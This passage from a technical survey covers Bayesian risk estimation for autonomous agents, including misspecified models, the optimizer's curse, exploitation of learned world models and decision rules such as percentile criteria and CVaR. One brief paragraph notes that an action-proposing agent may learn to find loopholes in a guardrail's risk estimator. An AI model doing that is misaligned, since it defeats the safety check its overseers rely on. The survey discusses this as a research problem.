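The relative error grows as the target gets stricter. With a target failure rate of 0.1%, the insurer with Weibull losses fails 32 times as often as intended, or 13 times as often with a better estimation method. With 100 past losses, the failure rates for exponential losses are 1.11%, 0.57% and 0.13%.

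The remedy is to set the capital from the predictive distribution, which averages over the posterior for θ instead of relying on one value. For ten losses and a 1% target, a prior proportional to 1/θ raises the capital from 4.6 to 5.8 times θ̂, and the failure rate is then exactly 1% whatever the true θ. Other priors give different rates, such as 0.6% for a flat prior and 1.5% for one proportional to 1/θ². Gerrard and Tsanakas prove a similar result for a wide class of distributions with two parameters.

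This is stronger than the calibration identity because it holds for each true parameter, not just on average over a prior. But it is still an average over data sets. An insurer whose past losses happen to average 30% too low will fail with a probability of 1.7% even after the correction. Gerrard and Tsanakas also assume that the insurer knows which family of distributions its losses follow, and say that their failure rates may therefore be a best case.

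Sharing data makes each insurer less likely to fail, but it also makes their failures correlated. If two insurers with exponential losses and a 0.5% target failure rate pool ten losses each, their individual failure rates drop from 1.42% to 0.91%. The probability that both fail stays at 0.02%, because they now make the same estimation error. The same applies to two robots that learn from a shared log.

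### When the belief converges on the truth

Bengio and colleagues give conditions under which more data will eventually identify the true environment. They assume that the agent has a finite or countable list of models, that the true model has a prior weight above zero, that no two models predict the same distribution of observations, and that the observations are independent draws from the true environment. As data accumulate, the posterior weight of the true model then approaches 1 with probability one, so the risk given belief approaches the true risk.

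How fast this happens depends on how different the models are. With each observation z, the logarithm of the odds of the true model against a rival M grows on average by their relative entropy:

Σ P_M*(z) × ln[P_M*(z) / P_M(z)]

On greasy planks, the log odds of the robot with two models shift towards the greasy-plank model by an average of 0.43 per crossing. The robot starts with odds of nine to one in favour of dry planks, and ln 9 is 2.2, so it needs about five crossings on average to reach even odds. If the true slip rate were 1% and the rival model's 1.1%, it would need nearly 100,000 crossings to go from even odds to 99 to 1 in favour of the true model.

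Each of the conditions can fail. A model with a prior weight of zero stays at zero, because Bayes' rule only multiplies the prior weight. Bengio and colleagues note that if the true model is missing, the weight concentrates on the models with the smallest relative entropy to it, and those models may be wrong about harm. If two models predict the same data, their relative odds never change, as with the two hypotheses about the parcel camera. The data must also be relevant to the risk. A robot that always takes the detour will still assign a 10% probability to greasy planks after a million trips. An agent's observations also aren't independent, because each state depends on the previous one and on the agent's action. Bengio and colleagues give an example in which the true model's weight does not approach 1 without independence.

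The proof only works if the list is countable. It first shows that the posterior converges with probability one if the true model is drawn from the prior. If convergence failed on greasy bridges with some positive probability, it would fail overall with at least a tenth of that probability, which contradicts the first step. The same argument works for any model with positive prior weight. But when a slip rate can be any number between 0 and 1, each exact value has zero weight, so convergence could fail for some values without changing the overall probability of convergence.

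This gap is harmless for a slip rate, because a Beta posterior narrows around any true rate if the trials continue. A Dirichlet posterior does the same for any action that the agent keeps trying. Convergence is not assured when the model space has infinitely many dimensions. Bengio and colleagues describe identifying the true models for which the posterior converges as a delicate problem, and cite papers by Freedman from the 1960s and by Diaconis and Freedman from 1986.

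Suppose a robot skids 1 metre with probability 1/2, 2 metres with probability 1/4, 3 metres with probability 1/8, and so on without limit. For every whole number n, the robot considers a model that matches these probabilities but rules out skids longer than n metres and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. It also considers one model that allows skids of any length but makes long ones much too rare. That model gives a skid of more than 5 metres a probability of 0.1%, while the true figure is 3.1%.

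The prior gives some weight to models arbitrarily close to the truth. For n = 20, no probability is off by more than one in a million. But each long skid eliminates every model that gave it zero probability. If the prior weights shrink fast enough as n grows, for instance as exp(−4ⁿ), the evidence can't make up for the surviving models' low prior weight. A hundred skids will usually include one of at least 7 metres. The models that allow it start with a weight of around e⁻¹⁶³⁸⁴, and the evidence favours them by a factor of only about e²⁹. The imbalance gets worse with more data, so the robot becomes certain of the wrong model and underestimates the risk of a long skid by a factor of 32.

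Nobody would choose this prior on purpose, but the weights of a very flexible model are hard to inspect, and checking that the prior excludes nothing would not have revealed the problem. Each truncated model fails because it gives zero probability to something that does happen, which makes its relative entropy to the truth infinite, however close its other probabilities are. Schwartz (1965) and later statisticians studied when a posterior does concentrate near the truth in such large spaces.

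## Wrong models, rare harms and the selection of actions that look safe

An agent's list of models almost never contains the true environment, a problem statisticians call misspecification. Any model small enough to compute with leaves out most details, such as how unevenly wood rots or which planks the fog settles on. With enough data, the agent will usually find the true model if it is on the list. Otherwise, the weights the agent gives its models must still add up to 1, so some wrong model ends up with most of the weight.

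Posterior weight gathers on the models with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. The statistician Robert Berk worked this out in 1966, and he was the first to study the question, according to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017). Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version for infinite-dimensional models in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006). Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin showed by examples in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) that a prior with weight all around the closest model isn't enough to guarantee this result without further assumptions.

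Each observation lowers a model's log-likelihood, compared with that of the true distribution, by an average equal to the relative entropy of the true distribution with respect to the model. Natural logarithms give this difference in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds in favor of the one with the higher likelihood by about 2.7.

### A large error about something rare

Suppose the robot records two things on every crossing. The wind comes from the left or the right, like the toss of a fair coin. Independently, a plank breaks once in 1,000 crossings. The robot has two models, and each gets one of these things wrong:

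| | Wind from the left | Plank breaks | Loss per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Model A | 50% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0059 nats |
| Model B | 60% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.0204 nats |

The losses are the relative entropies:

A: 0.001 × ln(0.001 / 0.000001) + 0.999 × ln(0.999 / 0.999999) = 0.0059

B: 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.6) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.4) = 0.0204

After 1,000 crossings the data favour model A by 14.5 nats on average, or odds of about two million to one. If the robot started with even odds, its risk given belief is now about one in a million, a thousandth of the true risk.

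By then the robot has probably seen a plank break. Each break moves the log odds 6.9 nats towards model B, but 1,000 wind readings move them 20.4 nats towards model A. After 10,000 crossings, about ten planks have broken under the robot, yet it is more confident than ever in model A, under which planks break once in a million crossings.

This happens because relative entropy weights each error by how often the event occurs. Model A would still be favored in the long run if it assigned a break a probability of one in a trillion. Even predicting a 56–44 split for the wind adds more relative entropy than understating the probability of the harm a thousandfold.

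Nobody would build a robot with just these two models, and a robot that kept separate counts for wind and planks would get both right. The example matters when a single set of parameters has to predict both common and rare events, as in a neural network that predicts everything a camera will show. *MiraBench* (2026), a test of such networks for robots, includes a case where the network was instructed to show a robot failing to lift a milk carton but produced a video of a clean, successful lift. The paper attributes this to training mostly on successes. This one illustrative case doesn't show how often such errors happen.

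### Confident and wrong

A posterior over bad models can become narrow. After a typical 1,000 crossings, the robot with models A and B has a 99.99% credible bound of one in a million, so the spread of its belief gives no sign that its models are bad.

The same thing happens when the robot estimates risk by counting. Suppose it assumes that a bridge has one fixed slip rate, but the chance of slipping on each step is 0.1% on ordinary days and 20% on icy ones. If one step in a hundred falls on an icy day, the robot will see about 30 slips in 10,000 steps. From a flat prior, its posterior has a mean of 0.31% and a standard deviation of 0.06%. That mean is about right as an average over the year, but the true risk on an icy morning is more than 350 standard deviations higher. More data of the same kind will only narrow the posterior further, because its width depends on the counts and not on whether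 a single rate describes the bridge.

A robot can become confident in one of two models even when both are equally bad. Suppose the wind is again equally likely to come from the left or the right, and the robot's two models put the chance of wind from the left at 40% and 60%. Neither is closer to the truth, so the log odds drift at random, and after 1,000 readings there is a 73% chance that the robot assigns more than 99% to one of them. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) discuss a case like this in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. When one model is better, they expect the posterior to concentrate on it eventually, though this may take longer than it would if the true model were among the candidates. They also cite a classification problem with infinitely many dimensions in which the posterior forever keeps most of its weight on bad models, although the bad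 model with the most weight keeps changing.

### Slower learning, checks and a reserve

Grünwald and van Ommen's repair is to make the agent learn more slowly. A tempered posterior raises the probability of the data to a power η between 0 and 1:

p_η(M | D) ∝ p(M) × P(D | M)^η

With η = 0.1, a thousand observations count as a hundred. Model A's lead after 1,000 crossings drops from 14.5 nats to 1.45, model B keeps a weight of 19%, and the risk given belief is about 1 in 5,200, a much better estimate than one in a million. But after 10,000 crossings the lead is back at 14.5 nats. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data by testing how well each value would have predicted every observation from the earlier ones. Their method helps when the posterior fails to settle on the closest model, but not when the closest model is the dangerous one.

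In a predictive check, the designer simulates new data from the fitted posterior and looks for ways in which the real data differ. Under model A, 1,000 crossings have only a 0.1% chance of including a broken plank, so one broken plank shows that the model is wrong. The true chance of seeing one is 63%. But the designer has to think of counting broken planks, because a general accuracy score would pass model A. Its average loss is 0.707 nats per crossing, compared with 0.701 for the truth. On the icy bridge, the total number of slips is consistent with the model, and only a check for slips that bunch together in time would find the problem. If the harm is so rare that it hasn't happened yet, the data contain no instance of it to check the model against.

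The designer can also set aside some probability for causes that no model covers. Philosophers of science call this leftover the catch-all hypothesis. With a reserve ε and a guess h at the probability of harm if something unmodelled is going on, the estimate becomes

(1 − ε) × (risk given belief) + ε × h

With ε = 1% and h = 10%, the estimated risk can't drop below 0.1%. Both ε and h are guesses, and data can't easily improve them. If the designer updates the catch-all's weight by Bayes' rule, the catch-all needs predictions of its own. Suppose it assigns equal probability to all four combinations of wind and plank. Model A then fits the data so much better that 20 crossings cut the catch-all's weight by a factor of about 800,000, and almost none of the reserve is left when the robot needs it. The designer therefore has to hold ε fixed by hand.

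A fixed reserve also adds the same amount to every action. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) mentions a robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped under its chassis and drove on, dragging them along. A fixed reserve would have been no larger at that moment than on an empty road. The reserve would have to grow in unfamiliar situations, which networks can't always detect.

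### The optimizer's curse

Choosing among several actions adds an error of its own, even when every estimate is unbiased. Suppose there are ten bridges, a step fails 5% of the time on each, and the robot tries 20 steps on each. A bridge has a 36% chance of showing no failures (0.95²⁰), so the chance that at least one of the ten shows none is

1 − (1 − 0.358)¹⁰ = 0.988

If the robot takes the observed frequency as its estimate of each bridge's risk and picks the bridge with the lowest estimate, that estimate is nearly always zero. The estimates average 5% over all ten bridges, as they should, but only 0.06% for the bridge it picks.

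Which bridge the robot chooses makes no difference here, since all ten are equally dangerous. The problem arises when the robot compares its estimate with a limit. If it may only cross where the risk is below 1%, it should refuse all ten bridges, but it will cross one 98.8% of the time.

Smith and Winkler named the problem in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). In their simplest example, an analyst estimates the values of three options. The true values are all zero, and the errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the expected disappointment is 0.85. Differences between the true values reduce the disappointment, but by less than the original paper suggested. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulation. When the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22, even though the analyst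 picks the best option 73% of the time.

### Why a correct posterior is immune

An agent that uses its posterior correctly doesn't suffer from the curse. Write a(D) for the action it picks after seeing data D, and R(a, D) for the risk given belief of action a. Once D is known, a(D) is just one particular action, so

E[ρ(M, a(D)) | D] = R(a(D), D)

Choosing an action gives the agent no new information, because it has already conditioned on everything that led to the choice. Its estimate for the chosen action is therefore correct on average over environments drawn from the prior, however many actions it chose from.

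For example, suppose slip rates vary from bridge to bridge and follow a Beta(1, 19) distribution, which has a mean of 5%. After 20 safe steps on a bridge, the posterior mean of its slip rate is 1/40, or 2.5%. Bridges with this record have an average slip rate of 2.5%, whether the robot chose from ten bridges or a thousand, but their observed slip frequency is zero. The robot chooses bridges by their records, and of the two estimates, only the posterior mean is right on average given those records.

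Smith and Winkler therefore recommend putting a prior on the true values and ranking the options by their posterior means. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a co-author of a similar paper, notes that both papers used hierarchical priors, whose spread is estimated from the data on all the options. On the ten equal bridges, the robot would see about ten failures in 200 steps, with no more variation between bridges than chance would produce, so it would move its estimate for a bridge with no observed failures most of the way to 5%.

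This immunity is easy to lose, partly because it requires the right prior. If all ten bridges fail 5% of the time, an agent with the overconfident prior Beta(1, 99) estimates the risk at a third of its true value on average. If the agent picks a bridge with a clean record, its estimate for that bridge is a sixth of the true value.

The robot also has to compute the posterior risk accurately. Suppose each of ten bridges has a 1% probability of being rotten, a rotten bridge is certain to collapse, and the robot draws 100 models for each bridge. A set of 100 draws misses the rotten case 37% of the time, so with probability 0.99 at least one bridge has an estimated risk of zero. The robot can remove this sampling error with little extra computation by using a fresh set of draws to judge the bridge it has picked, but this doesn't correct errors in the posterior itself.

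Finally, the choice must depend only on information the estimator has. If one program proposes actions and a guardrail checks them, the proposer may have information that the guardrail lacks. The proposal is then evidence that the guardrail should take into account. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem the related danger that the proposing agent may have learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

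### Good predictions and imaginary gains

Testing a model's predictions more carefully does little to reduce the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examines 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that fit a model to data, use it to find a better policy and report the improvement. All but two used a model to evaluate the new policy, and 35 used the same model that had produced it. Among the papers that gave a justification, the most common was that the model predicted well on held-out data.

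To test such evaluations, they simulated the problem of assigning refugees to cities so that as many as possible find work. They built the simulation so that no assignment could do better than a random one. The usual method still produced stable estimated gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugees range from 22% to 75%. The method would have produced similar estimates even if the real gains were zero, though this doesn't prove that they are. One of the groups that produced those estimates has since begun an evaluation that doesn't depend on a model, and its preliminary results appear promising.

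A common precaution is to split the data, choose the policy with one half and evaluate it with a model fitted to the other. Bastani and colleagues prove that this can fail too, even when the models are accurate, stable and calibrated, the past decisions were random and the model family includes the truth. This is because the two models can share a bias. Suppose a step in frost fails 30% of the time, but each half of the data contains only four such steps. With the Beta(1, 99) prior, which pulls estimates towards 1%, both models will put the risk at about 2% on average. The policy chosen with the first model then crosses in frost, and the second model also rates the crossing as low risk. Both models predict past data well because frost hardly occurs in it.

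An evaluation without a model counts only the past cases in which the action taken matches the one the new policy recommends, and weights them to make up for the rest. This works if the past decisions were random, but when there are many possible actions, few cases match and the estimate becomes very noisy. A rare harm may not have occurred in any of the matching cases.

### Planners and the errors of learned models

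A planner searches through thousands of action sequences in a learned model and returns the one that looks best. A sequence is more likely to be chosen if the model overestimates its outcome, a problem researchers call model exploitation. For instance, an agent in a simulated maze may plan a route through a wall because the model wrongly predicts that it can pass.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from their real performance. The paper proves that if an environment has finitely many states and actions and the agent can vary its policy continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or rates them all the same. This is because wherever the direction of improvement in the model differs from the direction in reality, some small change to the policy makes it better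 in one and worse in the other.

By itself this says little about safety, since a reversal between two nearly equal policies hardly matters. The paper therefore also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before the model and reality can disagree by more than ε in opposite directions. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the limit is

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here H is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which future rewards still count, and δ is the model's largest error in the probability of any set of next states. For ε = 1, an error of 1% allows a horizon of 11 steps and an error of 0.01% allows 101, so a model a hundred times as accurate lets the agent plan about nine times as far. Because δ is the largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent has no data on, it can be large even when the average error on the training data is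 low.

Average accuracy is a poor guide in experiments too. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from MR.Q, an agent that normally acts through a learned policy, and has it plan instead by looking some steps ahead in the model, taking the first action, and then planning again. This made the agent overestimate its future reward in nearly every environment, and planning improved its performance only in the environment where the overestimation was smallest. The model's prediction error showed no correlation with how well planning worked. A modified agent that also plans overestimated much less, so large overestimation isn't inevitable in practice.

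*Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality* (2026) measures the errors more directly, in a battle game with ten heroes in which teams destroy each other's towers. On the games used for training, the learned model was right about 71% of the tower falls it predicted, and it predicted about as many falls as really happened. On 100 real games that it hadn't seen, played by the final policy, it predicted poorly, and its errors favoured the policy. A model that kept learning from the policy's own games did better. In a separate comparison with everything else held equal, policies trained in the improved model did 9.2 percentage points better (interval 3.5 to 14.7).

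Robotics has similar cases. A model in *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026), trained on data from a single walking policy, predicted that another policy would walk steadily, but that policy collapsed immediately in a detailed simulator. *DreamTrue* (2026) compares predicted and actual success rates for robot arms. For a policy that never succeeds, the line fitted to the older models' predictions gives a success rate of almost 9%, because the models predict completed grasps where the real ones failed. Harm estimates from such a model would be too low for the policies that fail most.

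Training in an imperfect model can still improve a policy. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, trained policies for two real robot arms in a learned video model. Plain training in the model raised the success rate from 51.1% to 64.5% on one arm and from 15.5% to 18.9% on the other. Their method reached 80.0% and 28.9%. It starts many of the imagined attempts close to the decisive moment, so errors have less time to build up, and it updates the model with data from the improved policy. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small gaps between predicted and actual reward on one task, which it attributes to a short horizon and replanning at every step. These results concern average success, though, and a planner can do well on average while underestimating the risk of a rare accident.

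Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to repair the model without new experience. They look for transitions on which several versions of the model disagree, and ask which of two imagined sequences is more realistic. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correct transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when questions were chosen without regard to disagreement. A program that knew the true maze gave the answers, so human judges might do worse. Questions chosen by disagreement also tend to miss errors that all the versions share.

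The other fix is to collect data where the new policy goes, as the battle-game researchers did. Their agent could lose towers without real harm, but a robot would have to make the dangerous crossing to learn that its model of the crossing was wrong, so a cautious robot that stays away never discovers the error.

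## From a distribution over risk to a decision

A robot can lift parcels in two ways. Action A is an old grip that drops 2% of parcels, a figure that rests on thousands of trials. Action B is a new grip. The robot assigns 95% probability to a model in which B drops 0.1% of parcels and 5% to a model in which it drops 38.1%. The risk given belief for B is therefore the same as for A:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 38.1% = 2%

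Decision theorists disagree about whether the robot should be indifferent between A and B or count the wide spread of its belief against B.

### When the mean is enough

Under expected utility theory, the robot is indifferent between the two grips for a single parcel. Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms chooses as if they had one probability for each event and one utility for each outcome, and maximised average utility. A single lift has two possible outcomes, and the probability of a drop is 2% with either grip, so nothing else in the robot's belief affects the calculation.

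The same theory makes the spread matter when several outcomes depend on one unknown fact. Suppose the robot has to lift 100 parcels, all with the same grip:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of drops | 2 | 2 |
| Chance of at least one drop | 87% | 14% |
| Chance of ten or more drops | 0.003% | 5% |
| Average of the squared number of drops | 6 | 74 |

B will probably drop nothing, but there is a 5% chance that it will drop about 38 parcels. If every drop is equally bad, the expected loss is two parcels for both actions, and the robot still needs only the mean. If the first drop loses the contract and later ones change nothing, B is much better. If the company can absorb a few drops but not ten, or if losses grow with the square of the number of drops, the robot should choose A. The spread can therefore count for or against an action, depending on how losses combine. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive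 Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) develops a method for losses that aren't simple sums, and also applies a risk measure to the posterior.

The spread also matters if the robot can change grips along the way. If the robot drops the first parcel using B, the probability of the bad model rises from 5% to 95%. A robot that starts with B and switches permanently to A after the first drop will drop an average of 0.33 parcels out of 100, compared with 2 if it uses A throughout. It can abandon B if B turns out to be bad, whereas further trials of A would only confirm its 2% drop rate. The spread is then a reason to try B, provided that the robot can keep working after the first failure. A robot that falls into a river at the first failure can't use what it learned.

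### Ellsberg's urn

Many people would still prefer A for a single parcel. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and the standard example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 balls that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. You bet on the color of a ball drawn at random and win a prize if you are right. Given a choice between red and black, most people bet on red. Given a choice between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow", most people bet on "black or yellow". Both times they pick the bet whose chance of winning they know, which is one third for red and two thirds for "black or yellow".

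No single set of probabilities fits both choices. The first implies that red is more probable than black, and the second implies the opposite, even though adding yellow to both sides shouldn't change which is more probable. Ellsberg thought the choices were reasonable and said that Savage himself had made them.

Howard Raiffa replied that someone who dislikes the unknown proportion can toss a coin to choose between black and yellow. Their chance of winning is then one third whatever the proportion, the same as with red. This is a good reply for urns, but it's less useful to the robot because the robot has no way to bet on the new grip being bad.

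A better argument for choosing A is that the 5% weight may be little more than a guess. If the right weight is 10%, the risk of B is 3.9%, while the risk of A stays close to 2%. A defender of expected utility will answer that the right weight could also be 2%, which makes the risk of B 0.9%, and that an agent with a belief about the right weight can average over the possibilities to get a single weight. That answer works if the agent can form such a belief and has reason to trust it. The rules for ambiguity-averse agents are meant for cases where it can't form one or has no reason to trust it.

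### Two models of ambiguity aversion

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the best-known rule in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). The agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges each action by its lowest expected utility under any of them. If the only harm is the bad event, it chooses the policy with the smallest value of

max over p in C of E_p[ρ(M, π)]

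For the urn, C contains every proportion of black to yellow. The lowest chance of winning is one third for red against zero for black, and two thirds for "black or yellow" against one third for "red or yellow", which reproduces the usual choices. If the robot allows the weight of B's bad model to be anything from 1% to 10%, it judges B by a risk of 3.9% and chooses A. If C also contains distributions that give the bad model a weight of 100%, it judges B by a risk of 38.1%.

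One objection to the worst-case rule is that its choices depend heavily on which distributions are in C. A single distribution at the edge of the set can determine the choice, but would have no influence if it were just outside. Another objection is that the agent may reverse its own plans. Suppose you have bet on "black or yellow" and someone tells you that the ball isn't yellow. After you update by Bayes' rule, the chance of red is at least one third under every distribution in C, but the chance of black may be zero. Under the worst-case rule, you would now prefer to have bet on "red or yellow", which you rejected earlier. Both bets win if the ball is yellow, so you could have predicted that learning whether it was yellow would never make you prefer the bet you chose. An agent like this may even give up some reward to avoid receiving information, which is a problem for a robot that has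 to learn as it acts.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed a less extreme rule in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (2005). The agent keeps a single belief over models, computes the expected utility of an action in each, and passes the result through a curve φ before averaging. With V(M, π) for the expected total reward of policy π in model M, the score is

E[φ(V(M, π)) | D]

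If φ flattens out as V rises, a high V under one model only partly offsets a low V under another, so the agent penalizes spread. For example, a robot that averages the square of the risk treats B like an action with a known risk of 8.5%. If φ is a straight line, the agent judges actions by the mean of V alone.

Neither the data nor the value of the parcels determines φ, so somebody has to choose it. The rule also requires a line between ignorance and chance. If the manufacturer randomly set grip B to its good or bad state before every lift, the probability of a drop would still be 2%, but all of it would be chance, and the rule would add no penalty for ignorance. As the icy planks example showed, where that line falls depends partly on how someone describes the environment.

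Eriksson and Dimitrakakis use a rule of this form, though they don't present it as a model of ambiguity aversion. Their agent maximises

(1/β) × log E[exp(β V(M, π)) | D]

Hahami and colleagues apply this formula to reward scores but write the parameter differently, so that a negative β makes the agent cautious. In a grid world, the cautious agent behaved almost exactly like a neutral one, with a slight difference in the number of falls. In an option-pricing task, the agent was overly cautious at β = −0.001 but close to an ordinary agent at −0.01 and −0.1. In theory, caution should increase as β moves away from zero, so these results don't help a designer much in choosing β.

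### Percentiles

Engineers mostly use rules that refer to a stated share of the belief. The simplest rule to compare these with uses only the mean. *Constrained Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Linear Programming*, by Lee, Jang and colleagues, describes an agent that maximises expected reward while keeping the expected cost under the belief below a limit. If a drop has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.02 per lift, the agent is allowed to use either grip.

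The percentile criterion replaces the mean with a credible bound. For a risk, it selects the policy with the smallest x such that

P(ρ(M, π) ≤ x | D) ≥ 1 − δ

For rewards, the percentile criterion selects the policy with the largest y such that P(V(M, π) ≥ y | D) ≥ 1 − δ. Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, motivate it by noting that a strategy often performs differently from what its designer expected because the model's parameters are estimated from limited data. Their earlier conference paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration* (2007), describes the criterion as a trade-off between optimism and pessimism and proposes a way to decide when to spend money or time on reducing the uncertainty. *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*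 (2019) adds a practical reason for using the criterion: a guaranteed return makes a deployed policy less likely to disappoint the people who paid for it, and a low guarantee is a reason to gather more data first.

The criterion's weakness is that its bound, like Brown and Niekum's value at risk, ignores how bad the excluded cases are. With δ = 5%, the excluded cases include those in which grip B is dangerous, so B's bound is 0.1% and B looks twenty times as safe as grip A. With δ = 4%, B's bound is 38.1%.

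The criterion is also hard to compute. Planners usually work backwards, using the best value from each later state to find the best action now, but percentiles don't combine in this way. Suppose a bridge has two planks, each with an independent 4% probability of being rotten, and a rotten plank always breaks. The 95% bound on the risk of either plank alone is zero. But the probability that at least one is rotten is 7.8%, so the 95% bound on the risk of the whole crossing is 100%. A robot therefore can't work out the bound for the whole crossing if all it knows about the second plank is that plank's bound. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

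### Worst cases over credible sets

The usual way round this is robust planning. The designer builds a credible set 𝒫 of models and looks for the policy that does best in the worst of them:

max over π of min over M in 𝒫 of V(M, π)

If 𝒫 has a posterior probability of at least 1 − δ, then under the belief, the true value is at least the worst-case value with probability at least 1 − δ. Bengio and colleagues also take the worst case over plausible models, but they use it to bound the true risk. Mitta and colleagues bound the risk using the mean and variance of the belief.

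Russel and Petrik describe the standard construction. For each state and action, they allow any transition probabilities within a distance ψ of the posterior mean, where ψ is the smallest distance that the true probabilities exceed with a posterior probability below δ divided by the number of state-action pairs. A planner can then work backwards with

v(s) = max over a of min over p in 𝒫(s, a) of [r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′) v(s′)]

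Here v(s) is the worst-case value of state s, r is the reward and γ is a factor slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards. This works because the set is rectangular, meaning that choosing the worst transition probabilities for one state and action doesn't restrict the choice for another. Epstein and Schneider's *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003) uses a similar condition, under the same name, to keep Gilboa and Schmeidler's agents from reversing their plans. In both cases, the condition makes the set larger and the agent more cautious, because the set includes models in which everything goes wrong at once, like the worst model of the ten-plank bridge.

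A second source of excess caution appears even with a single state. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an action with three possible next states, worth 0.25, 0.25 and −1, and a Dirichlet posterior with counts of (10, 10, 1). The average result is at least 0.15 with 80% probability. The worst model in an 80% credible set gives only 0.025, because it puts the bad state's probability at 18%, when the 80% credible bound is 7.7%. The set has to be wide enough to cover uncertainty about how the first two states share their probability, even though that split doesn't affect the result. The planner then uses all of that width to raise the bad state's probability.

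Lobo and colleagues prove that, with plenty of data, any credible region must be wider in some direction than the percentile criterion requires, by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of states. For 50 states and a level of 95%, their formula gives a factor of about five. The region is so wide because it provides a guarantee for every policy at once, while the designer needs one only for the policy the robot will use.

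Two methods take advantage of this. Russel and Petrik's algorithm builds sets that are safe for a few candidate value functions, solves the robust problem, adds the resulting value function to the list, and repeats until the set is safe for its own solution. Lobo and colleagues do without explicit sets:

1. Draw many models from the posterior.
2. For each state and action, compute the one-step result under every drawn model, using the current estimates for later states.
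3. Take a low percentile of these results as the value of the action, and the best action's value as the new estimate for the state.
4. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

If the percentile in step 3 is δ divided by the number of states, the estimates are lower bounds for all states at once with a probability of at least 1 − δ. They tested the method on swimming up a river, managing stock and controlling pests, and measured the return that a policy reached or exceeded in 95% of models:

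| Method | River | Stock | Pests (few posterior samples) | Pests (more posterior samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile at each step | 68.5 | 458 | −3,102 | −4,577 |
| Best credible set for each task | 67.9 | 454 | −5,290 | −5,408 |
| Set from a distribution-free bound | 51.5 | 0 | −8,640 | −9,127 |

The gain over credible sets is large for pests and negligible for the other two tasks. For stock, another method that mixes average and cautious objectives did slightly better still, with 461. The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so the experiment measures how well each method uses a belief, not what happens if the belief is wrong.

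How often the robot will act helps determine whether the worst case over models is the right objective. Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, calls it a natural choice for a policy that will run many times in the same environment, because good and bad luck then average out and only the model matters. He also warns that this objective can sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a very unlikely one. If the bad model of grip B had a probability of 0.01% but remained in the set, the robot would still judge B by 38.1%.

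### Averaging over the worst models

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), which Brown and colleagues used for uncertain rewards, covers the whole of the bad tail and still takes account of how probable each model is. For any uncertain quantity X,

CVaR_α[X] = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

where q(u) is the value that separates the worst share u of the distribution from the rest. Eriksson and Dimitrakakis apply it to models only. They first average out chance, which leaves one expected reward V(M, π) per model, and then average over the worst share α of the posterior:

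E[V(M, π) | V(M, π) ≤ q(α)]

For risks, the same rule averages ρ(M, π) over the most dangerous share α of the belief. At α = 5%, the result for B is 38.1%. At 10%, the good model makes up half of the tail, and the result is 19.1%. At 100%, it is the ordinary mean of 2%. The result for A is always 2%, because the robot isn't uncertain about A. In the option-pricing task, the agent with the CVaR objective was one of the two that were overly cautious.

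This CVaR protects against bad models but not against bad luck in a good one. Rigter and colleagues apply CVaR to the total reward of a single run instead, which varies both because the model is unknown and because its transitions are random. The comparison between the grips then depends on the number of lifts:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 2% | 2% |
| Percentile, δ = 5% | 2% | 0.1% |
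| Percentile, δ = 4% | 2% | 38.1% |
| CVaR over models, worst 5% | 2% | 38.1% |
| CVaR over models and chance, worst 5%, one lift | 40% | 40% |
| CVaR over models and chance, worst 5%, 100 lifts | 5.4 drops | 38.1 drops |

For a single lift, drops make up 2% of outcomes with either grip, so the worst 5% of outcomes includes every drop and CVaR is 2/5 for both. Over 100 lifts, B is much worse. Under this version of CVaR, as in expected utility theory, the source of the uncertainty is irrelevant if the outcomes have the same probabilities. Under the version that covers only models, B is worse even for a single parcel, and the objections to ambiguity aversion also apply to a designer who uses it.

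### An adversary with a budget

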